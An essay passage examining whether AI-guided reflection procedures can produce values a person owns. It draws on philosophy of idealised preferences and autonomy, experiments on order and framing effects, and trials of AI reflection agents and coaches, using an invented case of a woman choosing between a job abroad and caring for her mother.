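# Can a fair procedure make the results of guided reflection a person's own?

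## What does the designer of a reflection procedure decide?

People often want things they would stop wanting if they knew more or thought longer. An adviser can serve a person's current wants or the wants that person would have after thinking the matter through. Since Henry Sidgwick in 1874, philosophers have tried to explain what is good for a person in terms of these better-informed wants, and AI researchers have adopted the idea as a way for machines to learn what people value.

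An idealised reflective preference is what a person would want or value after some specified improvement in information, reasoning or reflection. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the improvement. When the adviser is an AI system, a company, an engineer or a public body often makes that choice. If different improvements would lead the same person to different values, whoever chooses the improvement influences which values the person reaches.

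### Why advise people by what they would want?

Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 describe a simple case in which someone wants to drink from the glass on the table, thinking it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. An assistant that fetched the glass would satisfy the desire but poison the person. Correcting the belief is enough here, because the person wanted water all along.

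Correcting other mistakes changes the goal itself. A campaigner may lose her passion for a cause on discovering that she took it up to impress a friend. A man may know that the price of a new car would pay for several strangers' operations, and want the car anyway until he pictures one of the patients. In both cases, it is fair to ask why the later goal should count for more than the earlier one.

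Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers an answer for the case of a person's own well-being. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though the marriage would be doomed. He argues that she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire responds to an option as it is only if the person forms it with an accurate sense of what the option would be like. Sobel borrows Sidgwick's phrase for this ideal, a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

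Sobel is replying to the philosopher David Enoch, who argued that idealising makes sense only where there is an independent truth to track. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it that time, any reading would be right and fresh batteries would be pointless. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. Sobel answers that the improved person does have independent facts to track, namely what it would be like to live with each option, even if no further fact settles what she ought to want. That seems a good reason to give people accurate and vivid information. It helps much less with the rest of reflection, since even a perfect forecast of two lives does not settle whom a person should talk to before choosing between them.

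The most ambitious version for machines is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligent system that would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss the counterpart for a single person, as a technique an AI could use to learn that person's values with reasonable if imperfect accuracy.

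A much milder standard of the same family already applies to a commercial product. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, counts reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Applying the standard means estimating what the user would endorse after reflection she has not carried out.

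### Environment and strategy

In the essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor discusses how to reason about ethics if no moral truths hold for everyone. He divides a reflection procedure into a reflection environment and a reflection strategy. The environment is the options, information, people and tools available to the person reflecting. The strategy is how she uses them, including when she stops and forms convictions, by which Gloor means opinions that she guards against further change.

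His own favourite environment is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion on a lake, with the outside world paused. A well-intentioned, superintelligent AI adviser knows the various schools of philosophy and is instructed to advise without favouring any values. It answers questions and helps to set up experiments in virtual reality. The person can run a copy of her younger self to learn what she would have valued had she read certain authors in a different order. She can talk with simulated historical figures, live for a while as someone of another sex or class to test herself for bias, or give a copy of herself sharper reasoning and new emotions. The copies write reports for her, and she may let one of them choose her values. At the end, she or the copy she chose must give the adviser a precise statement of values.

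Gloor designed this environment to leave the person in charge as far as possible. She picks the questions and the experiments, and she decides when she has finished. He contrasts it with a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, written by the adviser, in which each set of answers leads to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. He expects many people would refuse the quiz because it gives them too little understanding and control. Its advantage is that its makers can design it to reliably avoid fanatical or unintended results. A designer who leaves more decisions to the person also gives her more ways to go wrong. In the open environment, for instance, she might ask for an experiment on types of pleasure and spend centuries in the simulation.

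### The choices in one case

The same decisions arise in more ordinary procedures. In an invented case, Ines is thirty-six and has worked for years towards a career as a field botanist. She has just been offered a four-year post abroad, but her mother has a progressive illness and needs daily care that Ines could give only by staying. She feels pulled both ways, and she asks an AI assistant to help her work out what she would want after proper reflection. They talk over a series of evenings, without virtual reality. Somebody still has to decide at least the following.

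| Choice | One way of settling it | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The likely course of her mother's illness | Accounts by people who gave up a career to care for a parent |
| Order | The post first, then the care | The care first, then the post |
| Company | Ines alone with the assistant | Her brother joins the conversations |
| Wording | "Taking up the post" | "Leaving your mother" |
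| Cognitive changes | She reflects in her present state of mind | She first does exercises meant to calm her |
| Stopping point | When her answer has stayed the same for a week | After a fixed number of conversations |

Gloor's essay gives reasons to expect these choices to matter. Reflecting alone for a long time could make a person lonely and bored, which may distort the result, but in company people want to impress others and sympathize with the values of those they love. Changes to a person's mind raise the question of whether she would still trust the judgment of the person she became. An adviser has no neutral wording to adopt, because all guidance has to take some form. Even asking for strong arguments is risky, because a search for whatever persuades most people may turn up arguments that work by exploiting quirks of the human mind.

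Gloor's list also includes competition and urgency, which are easier to overlook. In ordinary life people deliberate partly to show intelligence or loyalty. An environment without rivals could make their thinking purer, or could let their values drift away from anything that motivates them in daily life. Pausing the world would also remove urgency. Nobody would need rescuing, and Gloor suspects that people would then be less likely to build their lives around a pressing problem. If Ines reflects as though time had stopped, her mother gets no worse, so Ines loses sight of a large part of the case for staying before she has considered any arguments.

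Choosing when to stop reflecting also requires judgment. If there were moral truths for everyone to find, Ines could stop when she saw the answer. Gloor thinks there probably are none, in which case she may never get a clear signal to stop. He distinguishes open-minded strategies, which put off forming convictions in order to learn more, from conservative ones, which protect convictions the person already has. He rejects both extremes for nearly everyone and finds no single correct position between them. Every strategy has to become more conservative at some stage, or reflection never ends.

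Ines will make some of these choices herself, but others will already have been made for her, often by more than one party. For example, Anthropic sets Claude's default behaviour, businesses that build products on Claude can adjust it within limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits those businesses allow. Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business can switch this off, for instance to give users one-sided material for debating practice.

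### Path dependence

Reflection is path dependent when its endpoint varies with the order or manner in which a person meets the same material. Gloor suggests that this could happen, for example, if a person's attachment to her principles grew each time she brought everything she knew so far into balance. Material she met early would then have more influence on her conclusions than material she met later.

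A toy model illustrates the effect. Ines starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers favour the post and negative numbers favour caring for her mother. Each side has one argument, and the two are equally good. The first argument she hears moves her by 1 towards its side, and the second, heard after she has begun to settle, moves her back by only 0.5.

- Post first: 0 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.5
- Care first: 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5

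The woman hears the same two arguments in both cases, but takes the post in one and stays at home in the other. The numbers are illustrative, and finding out how strongly design affects real people would take experiments.

More information may not solve the problem. Suppose the arguments keep alternating between the sides and each has half the force of the one before. Ines's position approaches 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …, which is +2/3, if the first argument favors the post, and −2/3 if it favors care. Two versions of Ines could learn everything and stay on opposite sides. This result depends on earlier arguments weighing more. With just two arguments, if the second also moved her by 1, both orders would bring her back to 0, and if it moved her by more than 1, she would end up on the side it favored.

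Her starting point matters too. If she had begun at +2, strongly inclined to go, the two orders would have left her at +2.5 and +1.5, and she would have gone in both cases. In this model, order decides the outcome only for someone who is close to undecided, and the people most likely to ask for help may well be in that position.

For small matters, a careful designer can remove the effect of order. Sobel describes a test of which ice cream a person likes best: cleanse the palate between flavours, vary the sequence so that a trace of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour, and keep even the test's designer from knowing which answer to expect. The method works because the taster can always try again. Sobel also recalls an example of his own in which trying again is impossible, since nobody who has had many first kisses can experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.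 Ines is in a similar position. She cannot spend four years abroad and then find out what caring for her mother would have been like for a woman who had never left.

An AI with enough computing power might send simulated versions of her down both paths. Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider a scheme like this, in which the different versions of a person form a parliament and vote and trade with one another. They admit that the members might need to be chosen carefully, because many of the possible lives could drive the person living them insane. The designer would then choose the members of the parliament instead of the order of the arguments.

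### The problem of designer control

The designer here is whoever fixes the features of a procedure that the reflecting person does not fix. Designer control is the power to change where a person's reflection ends by changing the procedure. It requires no bad intent. The engineer who wrote the assistant's template may have put careers before families because that is alphabetical order, and in the toy model that order would be enough to send Ines abroad.

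Gloor thinks that much of what people learn in reflection works like discovery, but that they also have to create some of their values by committing themselves. If Ines's idealised values were all there for her to discover, every sensible, open-minded procedure would lead her to the same result, and the designer's choices would affect only how quickly and pleasantly she got there. But where she has to create her values, in his view, small differences in the set-up can change the outcome.

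To the extent that the result does shift with the template, advice based on idealised reflective preferences needs support that ordinary advice doesn't. If a friend tells Ines to take the post, she can weigh that as the friend's opinion. But an assistant that reports what she would want on reflection is claiming to speak for her, and the report alone can't justify that claim if another template would have produced the opposite one.

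One proposal is that a legitimate procedure makes the result Ines's own because of how she reached it, even though another procedure would have led elsewhere. Defenders of this proposal can appeal to four safeguards. With user choice, Ines picks the procedure and the designer carries it out. Transparency requires the designer to tell her how the procedure works and which way it tends to move people. Neutrality requires a procedure that favours neither the post nor the care, although Gloor describes even his imagined adviser as neutral only as far as possible. With public deliberation, citizens debate and decide together which procedures an assistant may use, instead of leaving the decision to the company.

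## How far does design change where people's reflection ends?

The toy model of Ines's choice used invented numbers. To find out whether a procedure changes real people's conclusions, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to different procedures, give them the same material and compare their conclusions. Few trials have done this with an AI system guiding the reflection. Experiments with simpler changes, such as swapping the order of two moral problems, began earlier and have found larger effects.

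### Talking to an agent or writing alone

In 2025, Serena Soh and colleagues ran one of the AI trials, on career choice. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes its design and results. The first round had 165 American students, and the second recruited a national sample of young adults, 224 of whom completed the trial. Over four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy against it, planned three concrete steps, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this either in conversation with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a static online form.

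Both groups covered the same topics in the same order, and in the second round people in each group wrote about 1,400 words on average. The trial therefore changed one part of the reflection environment and kept most of the rest the same. Daily surveys suggested that the programme worked in both formats, but by the end of the second round the people who had talked with the agent were less settled than those who had written alone.

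| Outcome in the second round | Agent users compared with journalers | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a chosen path in depth | Lower | −.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | Lower | −.07 |
| Making career commitments | Lower | −.07 |
| Making commitments in general | Lower | −.05 |
| Career doubt | Higher | +.04 |
| Career flexibility | Higher | +.06 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | Lower | −.08 |
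| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | Higher | +.13 |

These differences are small. With a coefficient of .08, the group averages differ by roughly 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on how the analysts coded the two groups. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen journaler would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 52 to 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the format made no difference. The differences were statistically significant only in the second round, and career doubt was an exploratory outcome that Soh's team had not preregistered.

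It isn't clear that the agent users ended up worse off in their careers, since a twenty-five-year-old who stays flexible may avoid a bad choice. These outcomes measure how firmly people held their plans, not whether the agent sent them towards different careers. Firmness still matters here, because forming convictions is part of how reflection ends. If Ines leaned towards the post after either procedure but held that view more loosely after one of them, a single call from her brother might change her mind only in that case.

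### Repeated demands to decide

Soh's team suggested that people who write alone feel more in charge of their reflections than people who respond to an agent. The trial measured outcomes, so it could not test this. Nepal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts, which contained 17,930 messages across the two rounds. Two people coded a sample by hand, and language models coded the rest after the researchers had checked the models' labels against the human ones.

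One of the codes marked every message in which the agent asked a participant to settle on a single goal, obstacle, strategy or step. The form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever the person typed. The agent almost always asked again if the answer wasn't a decision. In one exchange, it asked whether seeking advice or applying widely was the better way to find a higher-paid job. The participant wanted to do both. The agent praised the idea and asked which felt like the right next step, and the participant guessed that it would be asking for advice, maybe next week.

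In the second round, participants answered 1,145 of these demands, and about 15% of the answers were not decisions. When the agent asked again, just over half of the exchanges ended in a commitment. On a five-point scale of how certain the wording sounded, these commitments averaged 3.82, compared with 4.31 for demanded decisions overall and 4.35 for decisions people volunteered. Nearly half of the demands also contained praise, often for an option the person was supposed to be choosing freely.

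Among the 107 participants with complete data, those who received more demands over the four days reported more career doubt at the end (standardised coefficient .25). This is much larger than the .04 difference in doubt between the agent and the form, but it describes how doubt varied among people who all used the agent. The association remained after the researchers controlled for initial doubt, age and gender, and, in further checks, for how much participants wrote and how long they spent.

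The link between demands and doubt is still observational, because nobody assigned the number of demands at random. The agent repeated itself when a person hesitated, so someone who was already wavering would receive more demands and might also finish with more doubt because of that wavering. A questionnaire filled in before the programme can't capture all of the wavering that begins during it. The same problem appeared with praise. People who received more praise also reported more doubt, but the link vanished once the researchers accounted for doubt at the start, because doubtful people had drawn more praise.

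There are other reasons for caution. The link was the only one of 32 to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. It fell to .13 when the researchers left out the planning day, which had the most demands, and in the smaller first round it was .10 and not significant. Before opening the data, the researchers had also recorded two related predictions, that people who faced more demands would keep more careers open and would feel more torn by other people's advice. The data supported neither. Even if pressing people does cause doubt, it can't explain all of the trial's results, because participants who received more demands reported, if anything, slightly more commitment-making, whereas the agent group as a whole reported less.

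### A career coach and a questionnaire

A second trial compared conversation with writing and looked at what people did afterwards. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomised 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States. They analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and came back two weeks later. Everyone set three goals for the coming month. One group first talked for about twenty minutes with "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which also helped them word the goals. Another group answered written questions on closely matched topics, and a control group entered goals with no support.

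On a seven-point scale of progress, the coached group averaged 3.45, the questionnaire group 3.34 and the control group, which had no support, 3.02. The coached group scored a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group, but its lead of 0.08 standard deviations over the questionnaire group was not significant. The coach made people feel more accountable to someone for what they did next than the questionnaire did, by 0.43 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in how committed they felt to their goals or in how far they pursued them for their own reasons.

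Leon's result does not necessarily conflict with Soh's trial, where conversation left people less committed. Leon's trial had about 110 people in each group, and a trial of that size would usually miss differences as small as the ones Soh found. The 95% confidence interval for the coach's advantage in progress runs from roughly −0.19 to +0.35 standard deviations. The tasks also differed. Leon's users had one session on goals for the next month, while Soh's participants spent four days on career direction.

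The paper's title attributes the coach's effect to accountability, and a statistical model comparing the coach with the questionnaire gives this some support. People who felt more accountable made more progress, and the coached group felt more accountable. But the researchers randomised only the format, so the link between felt accountability and progress is correlational too, and the overall difference in progress it is meant to explain was not significant. The evidence that the coach increased felt accountability is stronger, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. Feeling accountable to an assistant might help Ines once she had decided to take the post, but while she was still deciding, it could make it harder for her to say that she didn't know.

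### The order of moral cases

Both trials changed a whole medium. Experiments on the order in which cases are presented isolate a single feature. Philosophers are a demanding test group for these experiments because they examine moral problems for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested them with variants of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a person into the boxcar's path.

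Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* that the order of such cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. For a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of Push, some saw a third version, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the boxcar.

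Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop, moving from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People seem to hold their judgments about Switch loosely enough to adjust them to match a firmer one. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

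Because the order was random, the gap between those percentages means that, sampling error aside, at least 21 in every 100 people would have given the other kind of answer if they had seen the two cases in the reverse order. The true share could be higher, since some people may have moved against the trend, which would shrink the gap.

Changing the wording had an even stronger effect. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The programmes were described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. A parallel scenario involved a nuclear accident. In the first scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as people saved. Among the other academics,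 the figures were 83% and 43%.

Half of the participants were told to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides, and to imagine other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley problems as the other participants, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. Being familiar with the cases, claiming expertise on them or having had a stable opinion beforehand didn't protect philosophers either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second.

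Some of these people may have been responding sensibly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If they do, the safe programme really is better under the first description and worse under the second. But then the wording should have had just as strong an effect in the second scenario people saw, and it didn't. Their second answers moved towards the ones people gave under the opposite wording, as if the first description still influenced them.

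Judgments about hypothetical cases are only indirectly related to a person's values. It would be more worrying for idealised reflective preferences if the order of cases also changed the principles people accept, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2012 study, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, against 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to influence answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. For holders of doctorates who specialised or had competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

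The 2015 experiment did not replicate this effect. Philosophers accepted the doctrine at nearly the same rate in both orders, 59% with Switch first and 62% with it second. But only 66 of them were new to such research and took part under conditions close to the original study's, too few to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. On present evidence, a designer could expect order to change people's verdicts on particular cases but couldn't count on it to change the principles they accept.

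Other research supports the finding about cases. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several studies in which people judged Switch less permissible after a case like Push. The findings on wording need more qualification. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a preregistered study of five ways of framing a moral problem. Overall, the framings influenced moral philosophers, and the effect did not differ significantly in size from the effect on laypeople. But only one framing clearly influenced the philosophers when each was considered separately. It described a choice between a safe and a risky option in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. A simpler contrast between saving and killing influenced only laypeople. Whether people judged an act as its agent or as an observer, which had mattered in an earlier study,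 appeared to have no effect. A procedure may therefore have several features that seem open to manipulation but only one or two that would make much difference.

### From a minute to months

The largest effects of design appeared where people reflected for the shortest time. Even the participants who had to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, and they had nothing at stake. Soh's participants spent four days on a decision about their own lives, and the measured differences between formats were modest. The two sets of experiments changed different things, so comparing them can't show whether longer reflection reduces the influence of design. Nobody has yet run the trolley experiment over four days, or reversed the order of questions in a career programme and compared the careers people chose.

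Averages may also hide larger movements. A small difference between groups could mean that everyone moved a little, a few people moved a long way, or many moved in opposite directions. The toy model suggests that larger movements are most likely among people who are nearly undecided, but neither AI trial reported separate results for them.

Ines's situation lies well outside this evidence. No study here followed people through months of reflection on their fundamental values with an assistant much more capable than GPT-4o. Such an assistant could learn which order of topics moved her in particular, and might then influence her far more than a fixed script would. It could also take her through the material in both orders and point out where her answers changed. The experiments give little reason to think one of these outcomes is more likely than the other. They do show that the way someone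 presents a question can influence even careful, educated people.

### Steering and side effects

A designer can steer people only with features whose effects she can predict. The order of trolley cases is one such feature. By 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had correctly predicted which order would lead more people to treat the two cases alike. A designer who knew of their work and wanted a particular verdict on Switch would know which case to put first.

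Soh's result looks more like a side effect. The programme aimed to help people explore careers and commit to one, and Stanford IRISS, the social science institute that supported her research, describes interventions meant to promote healthy identity development in young adults. But the agent's version left people less committed than a plain form did. There had been little reason to expect this, since users in earlier studies had said that conversation deepened their reflection. The instructions for each activity also told the agent to obtain a decision. They seemed to work within a session, as people sounded slightly more certain, on average, at the end than at the beginning, and the doubt appeared only in the survey after the programme.

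With such an agent, Ines might finish less sure of her decision without anyone intending it, and no one could have warned her because no one knew about the effect. A company that had never tested its assistant against a simple form might sincerely describe it as a neutral aid to thinking.

Once someone has measured a design's side effects, designers can use them to steer people. Nepal and colleagues recommend that a reflection agent ask for each decision only once, treat "I'm not sure" as an answer, and never praise an option while asking the person to choose. An experiment that randomly varied the number of requests could establish whether the requests cause doubt. If they do, whoever sets that number in the next assistant will knowingly be choosing how sure of themselves its users are likely to be.

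## What makes a value or decision a person's own?

Suppose the assistant's template puts the care first, and after several evenings Ines decides to turn down the post and look after her mother. She is sincere. In the toy model, she would have gone abroad if the template had put the post first. Suppose also that her relatives have always assumed that daughters nurse their parents, and that nobody has asked her brother to do it.

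A person has ownership of a value or decision when it counts as her own and speaks for her. This is a normative status, whereas felt ownership is the psychological sense that a value, goal or decision is one's own. Researchers can measure felt ownership with a questionnaire, but the feeling can be mistaken. Someone might feel that a value is her own when another person instilled it in her, or feel estranged from one she has lived by for years.

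Philosophers mostly discuss ownership under the heading of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competence and authenticity. Competence covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control, while authenticity requires a person to act on desires that are in some sense hers. Ines is clearly competent, but the main accounts differ on authenticity.

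### Endorsing one's own desires

People have desires about their desires. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, used this fact to distinguish two drug addicts. One hates his craving and can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", while the other is glad to act on the same craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but theorists of autonomy adopted the idea. He later argued that a desire is a person's own only if they identify with it wholeheartedly.

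By this standard, Ines owns her decision if she wants to stay and also wants that wish to govern what she does. She wouldn't own it if she stayed out of guilt that she wished she didn't feel. A procedure built on this account would need to cover her motives as well as her preference, but not where those motives came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that, on accounts of this type, neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher-order attitudes affects whether she governs herself. Ines could therefore own her decision whether she stayed or left, whatever the order of the template.

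Critics object that a hypnotist could give Ines both the wish to stay and a wholehearted approval of that wish. She would then pass the test, although she seems clearly to be under another person's control. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He argued that circumstances nobody chose shape everyone, and that what matters is the stance a person takes towards the desires she finds in herself. No one does choose her own upbringing, but if Frankfurt is also right about ownership, a designer skilled enough to produce both a preference and the approval of it could make that preference a person's own whenever he liked.

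### The regress of endorsement

Endorsement is itself an attitude with a history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman who was raised to believe that women ought to be subordinate to men and who, on reflection, approves of her own submissiveness. Her approval can hardly make the submissiveness her own unless the approval is already her own. If only a further endorsement could make the approval her own, that endorsement would need another, and so on without end.

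Ines faces a practical version of this problem. The conversations that led her to want to stay may also have changed the standards by which she approves of that desire. The assistant could ask whether she approves of those standards or would choose the same procedure again, but the conversations will have influenced her answers too.

Frankfurt first argued that the regress ends when a person commits herself to a desire without reservation, because no question then remains about her higher-order desires. But she could stop asking whether she endorses the desire without having answered the question. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which is the absence of restlessness or resistance about what moves a person. Because satisfaction is an absence, it doesn't require another act of approval. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, grants that both proposals end the regress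 but argues that identification is too strong a criterion of personhood and satisfaction too weak.

The weakness matters for Ines, because several long evenings might wear her out. If the assistant stops once her answer has stayed the same for a week, it will detect that she has stopped resisting, but not whether she stopped because she was convinced or because she was tired.

The alternative is to make ownership depend partly on something other than endorsement. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's structural answer to the regress with the procedural answers of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, who add conditions on how a person's attitudes come about.

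### Independence from manipulation

Dworkin's condition is procedural independence, which requires that a person's identification with her desires be free of influences that subvert her capacity to reflect, such as hypnotic suggestion, manipulation and deception. Other people may still influence her. Ines may give her brother's opinion great weight, or devote herself to her mother, and still be procedurally independent, because the condition concerns how she came to hold her values and leaves their content open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later stopped requiring identification and held that autonomy involves, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires.

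A reflection procedure would then need a list of forbidden influences, and it would have to let Ines reopen the question. The list would clearly forbid the assistant to invent a worse prognosis for her mother or hide that the post allows home visits. The order of topics is harder to classify. Some topic has to come first, and starting with her mother's care deceives nobody, but that choice may determine the result.

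This difficulty is the main objection to the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if an account merely stipulates that some influences interfere with reflection, it remains mysterious why those influences and not others threaten self-government. Saying that the bad influences are the ones that undermine independence would be circular. A defender can answer that people often recognise clear cases before they have a theory of them, as courts do when they set aside a will that a carer bullied someone into signing. That answer works for threats and lies, but it gives a designer little guidance about an influence as mild and unavoidable as the order of topics.

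### Learning how the attitude arose

Christman lets the person herself judge the influences on her desires. In the 1990s he proposed that a desire is authentic if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted it if she had. In his 2009 version, the test is whether she would be alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on the historical process that led to it. Alienation can be a negative judgment or a negative emotional reaction.

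This test fits the problem of design more closely than the earlier ones. Someone could tell Ines that the template put the care first and that, for people as undecided as she was, the other order tends to produce the other answer. The decision passes if she says she would have chosen her mother eventually, and fails if she feels that the assistant tricked her. The test is possible only if the procedure keeps an accurate history of how her view developed. But the test is hypothetical, so she may own a decision without ever having examined its history.

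Paul Benson objects that some influences go too deep for the person to resent. Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts his example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks and regularly feels bad about herself for not having "the right look". She has absorbed the idea that appearance measures worth so thoroughly that learning where it came from would probably not trouble her. Ines might react the same way if told that she wants to stay partly because she grew up hearing from her family that daughters nurse their parents. She might still think the expectation is obviously right.

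Proceduralists reply that their standard also requires the reflection itself to be free of distortion. If the student's upbringing has damaged her ability to question the norm, her lack of alienation does not show that the norm is her own. This reply helps, but proceduralists must then say which influences count as distortions, as Dworkin had to. A milder form of the regress also remains, because Ines would judge the history of her decision from the point of view that this history gave her.

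The test may also reject values that are the person's own. People disapprove of some of their traits and yet recognise them as theirs. Killmister calls this authentic alienation, and argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that it is a problem for every theory based on endorsement or non-alienation. Ines could resent her sense of duty and still be a thoroughly dutiful person. Killmister responds by separating two forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy. An assistant that asked Ines only whether she was comfortable with her motives would miss this distinction.

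### Values that someone implanted

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but prefers an easier life. Her dean then has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's, and Beth reflects on her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. The two women now have matching motives and attitudes towards those motives, but most readers think only Ann's values are her own.

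Mele's explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values that she can't, in practice, get rid of. He therefore asks whether a reflection procedure changes a person's values through her own thinking, and whether she can still undo the changes afterwards. Most of what Ines's assistant does would pass, since it gives her information and she weighs it. The order of topics partly fails, because reflection did not weaken the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, so order seems to work at least partly outside the control of deliberate thought. But Ines, unlike Beth, can still change her mind later.

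Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody governs herself if prior causes fully determine what she does, think that Mele has drawn the line in the wrong place. On their view, the brainwashing is just a vivid example of what happens whenever events outside a person's control determine her motives. Ann did not choose the parents and teachers who made her diligent. Incompatibilists argue that if their influence is acceptable, the dean's should be too, and if his isn't, nobody's values are her own. Mele can reply that forming a mind differs from overriding one, because a small child has no developed capacity for self-control to bypass, and a decent upbringing builds that capacity. This reply gives some reason to worry more about a designer who works on an adult with settled values than about one who helps her to think. It doesn't settle the many cases in between, where an assistant both strengthens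 a person's reasoning and steers it.

### Conditions beyond the person's own mind

Marina Oshana doubts that any fact about a person's psychology is enough to make them autonomous. She thinks autonomy requires actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of one's life, which overlaps with the political ideal of not living under someone else's domination. Her example is a woman under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself, travel without a male relative or have custody of her children. Oshana holds that even if the woman endorses this life, she isn't autonomous, because other people control it.

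Ines is not in that position. But suppose no paid care were available, her brother refused to help, and her relatives would cut her off if she went. Better conversations with the assistant would not then make her decision more her own in Oshana's sense. A procedure based on Oshana's view would have to cover her options as well as her thinking, and allow her to ignore the assistant or leave without a penalty.

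Stoljar focuses on the content of what people want. In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), she argues that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, however carefully the person has reflected. If Ines is staying because she believes that care is a daughter's job and not a son's, her decision is not autonomous on this view, even if she would not feel alienated from it on learning its history. A procedure would have to help her identify and examine that norm, perhaps by having her consider what she would expect of her brother in her place.

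Critics say that such accounts confuse ruling oneself with ruling oneself rightly. A bad choice, or the choice of a life of obedience, can still be a person's own. Andrea Westlund adds that it is disrespectful to tell a woman who freely accepts a traditional role that the role itself makes her choice less than her own. Westlund would look instead at whether the woman is prepared to answer other people's criticisms, even if they don't change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. One is that denying that a person is autonomous doesn't by itself show disrespect for her. The other, from Catriona Mackenzie, is that autonomy has several dimensions, so a woman may be good at governing herself and yet lack the opportunities that self-determination requires.

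More examples may not settle the dispute, because feminist theorists do not share intuitions about autonomy under oppression (Khader 2020). Some consider the woman who reflectively accepts that wives should submit autonomous, while others think any theory that counts her as autonomous must be wrong. A company that built Stoljar's condition into an assistant would have to decide whether the expectations of Ines's family were oppressive or merely traditional, a judgment that Christman leaves to Ines.

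### Goals that an AI wrote

Except for the substantive and relational views, these accounts rely heavily on what the person would say about her own attitude. A designer might therefore want to decide whether a result is a person's own by asking her afterwards whether she stands by it. How well that would work depends partly on what makes people feel that a goal is theirs.

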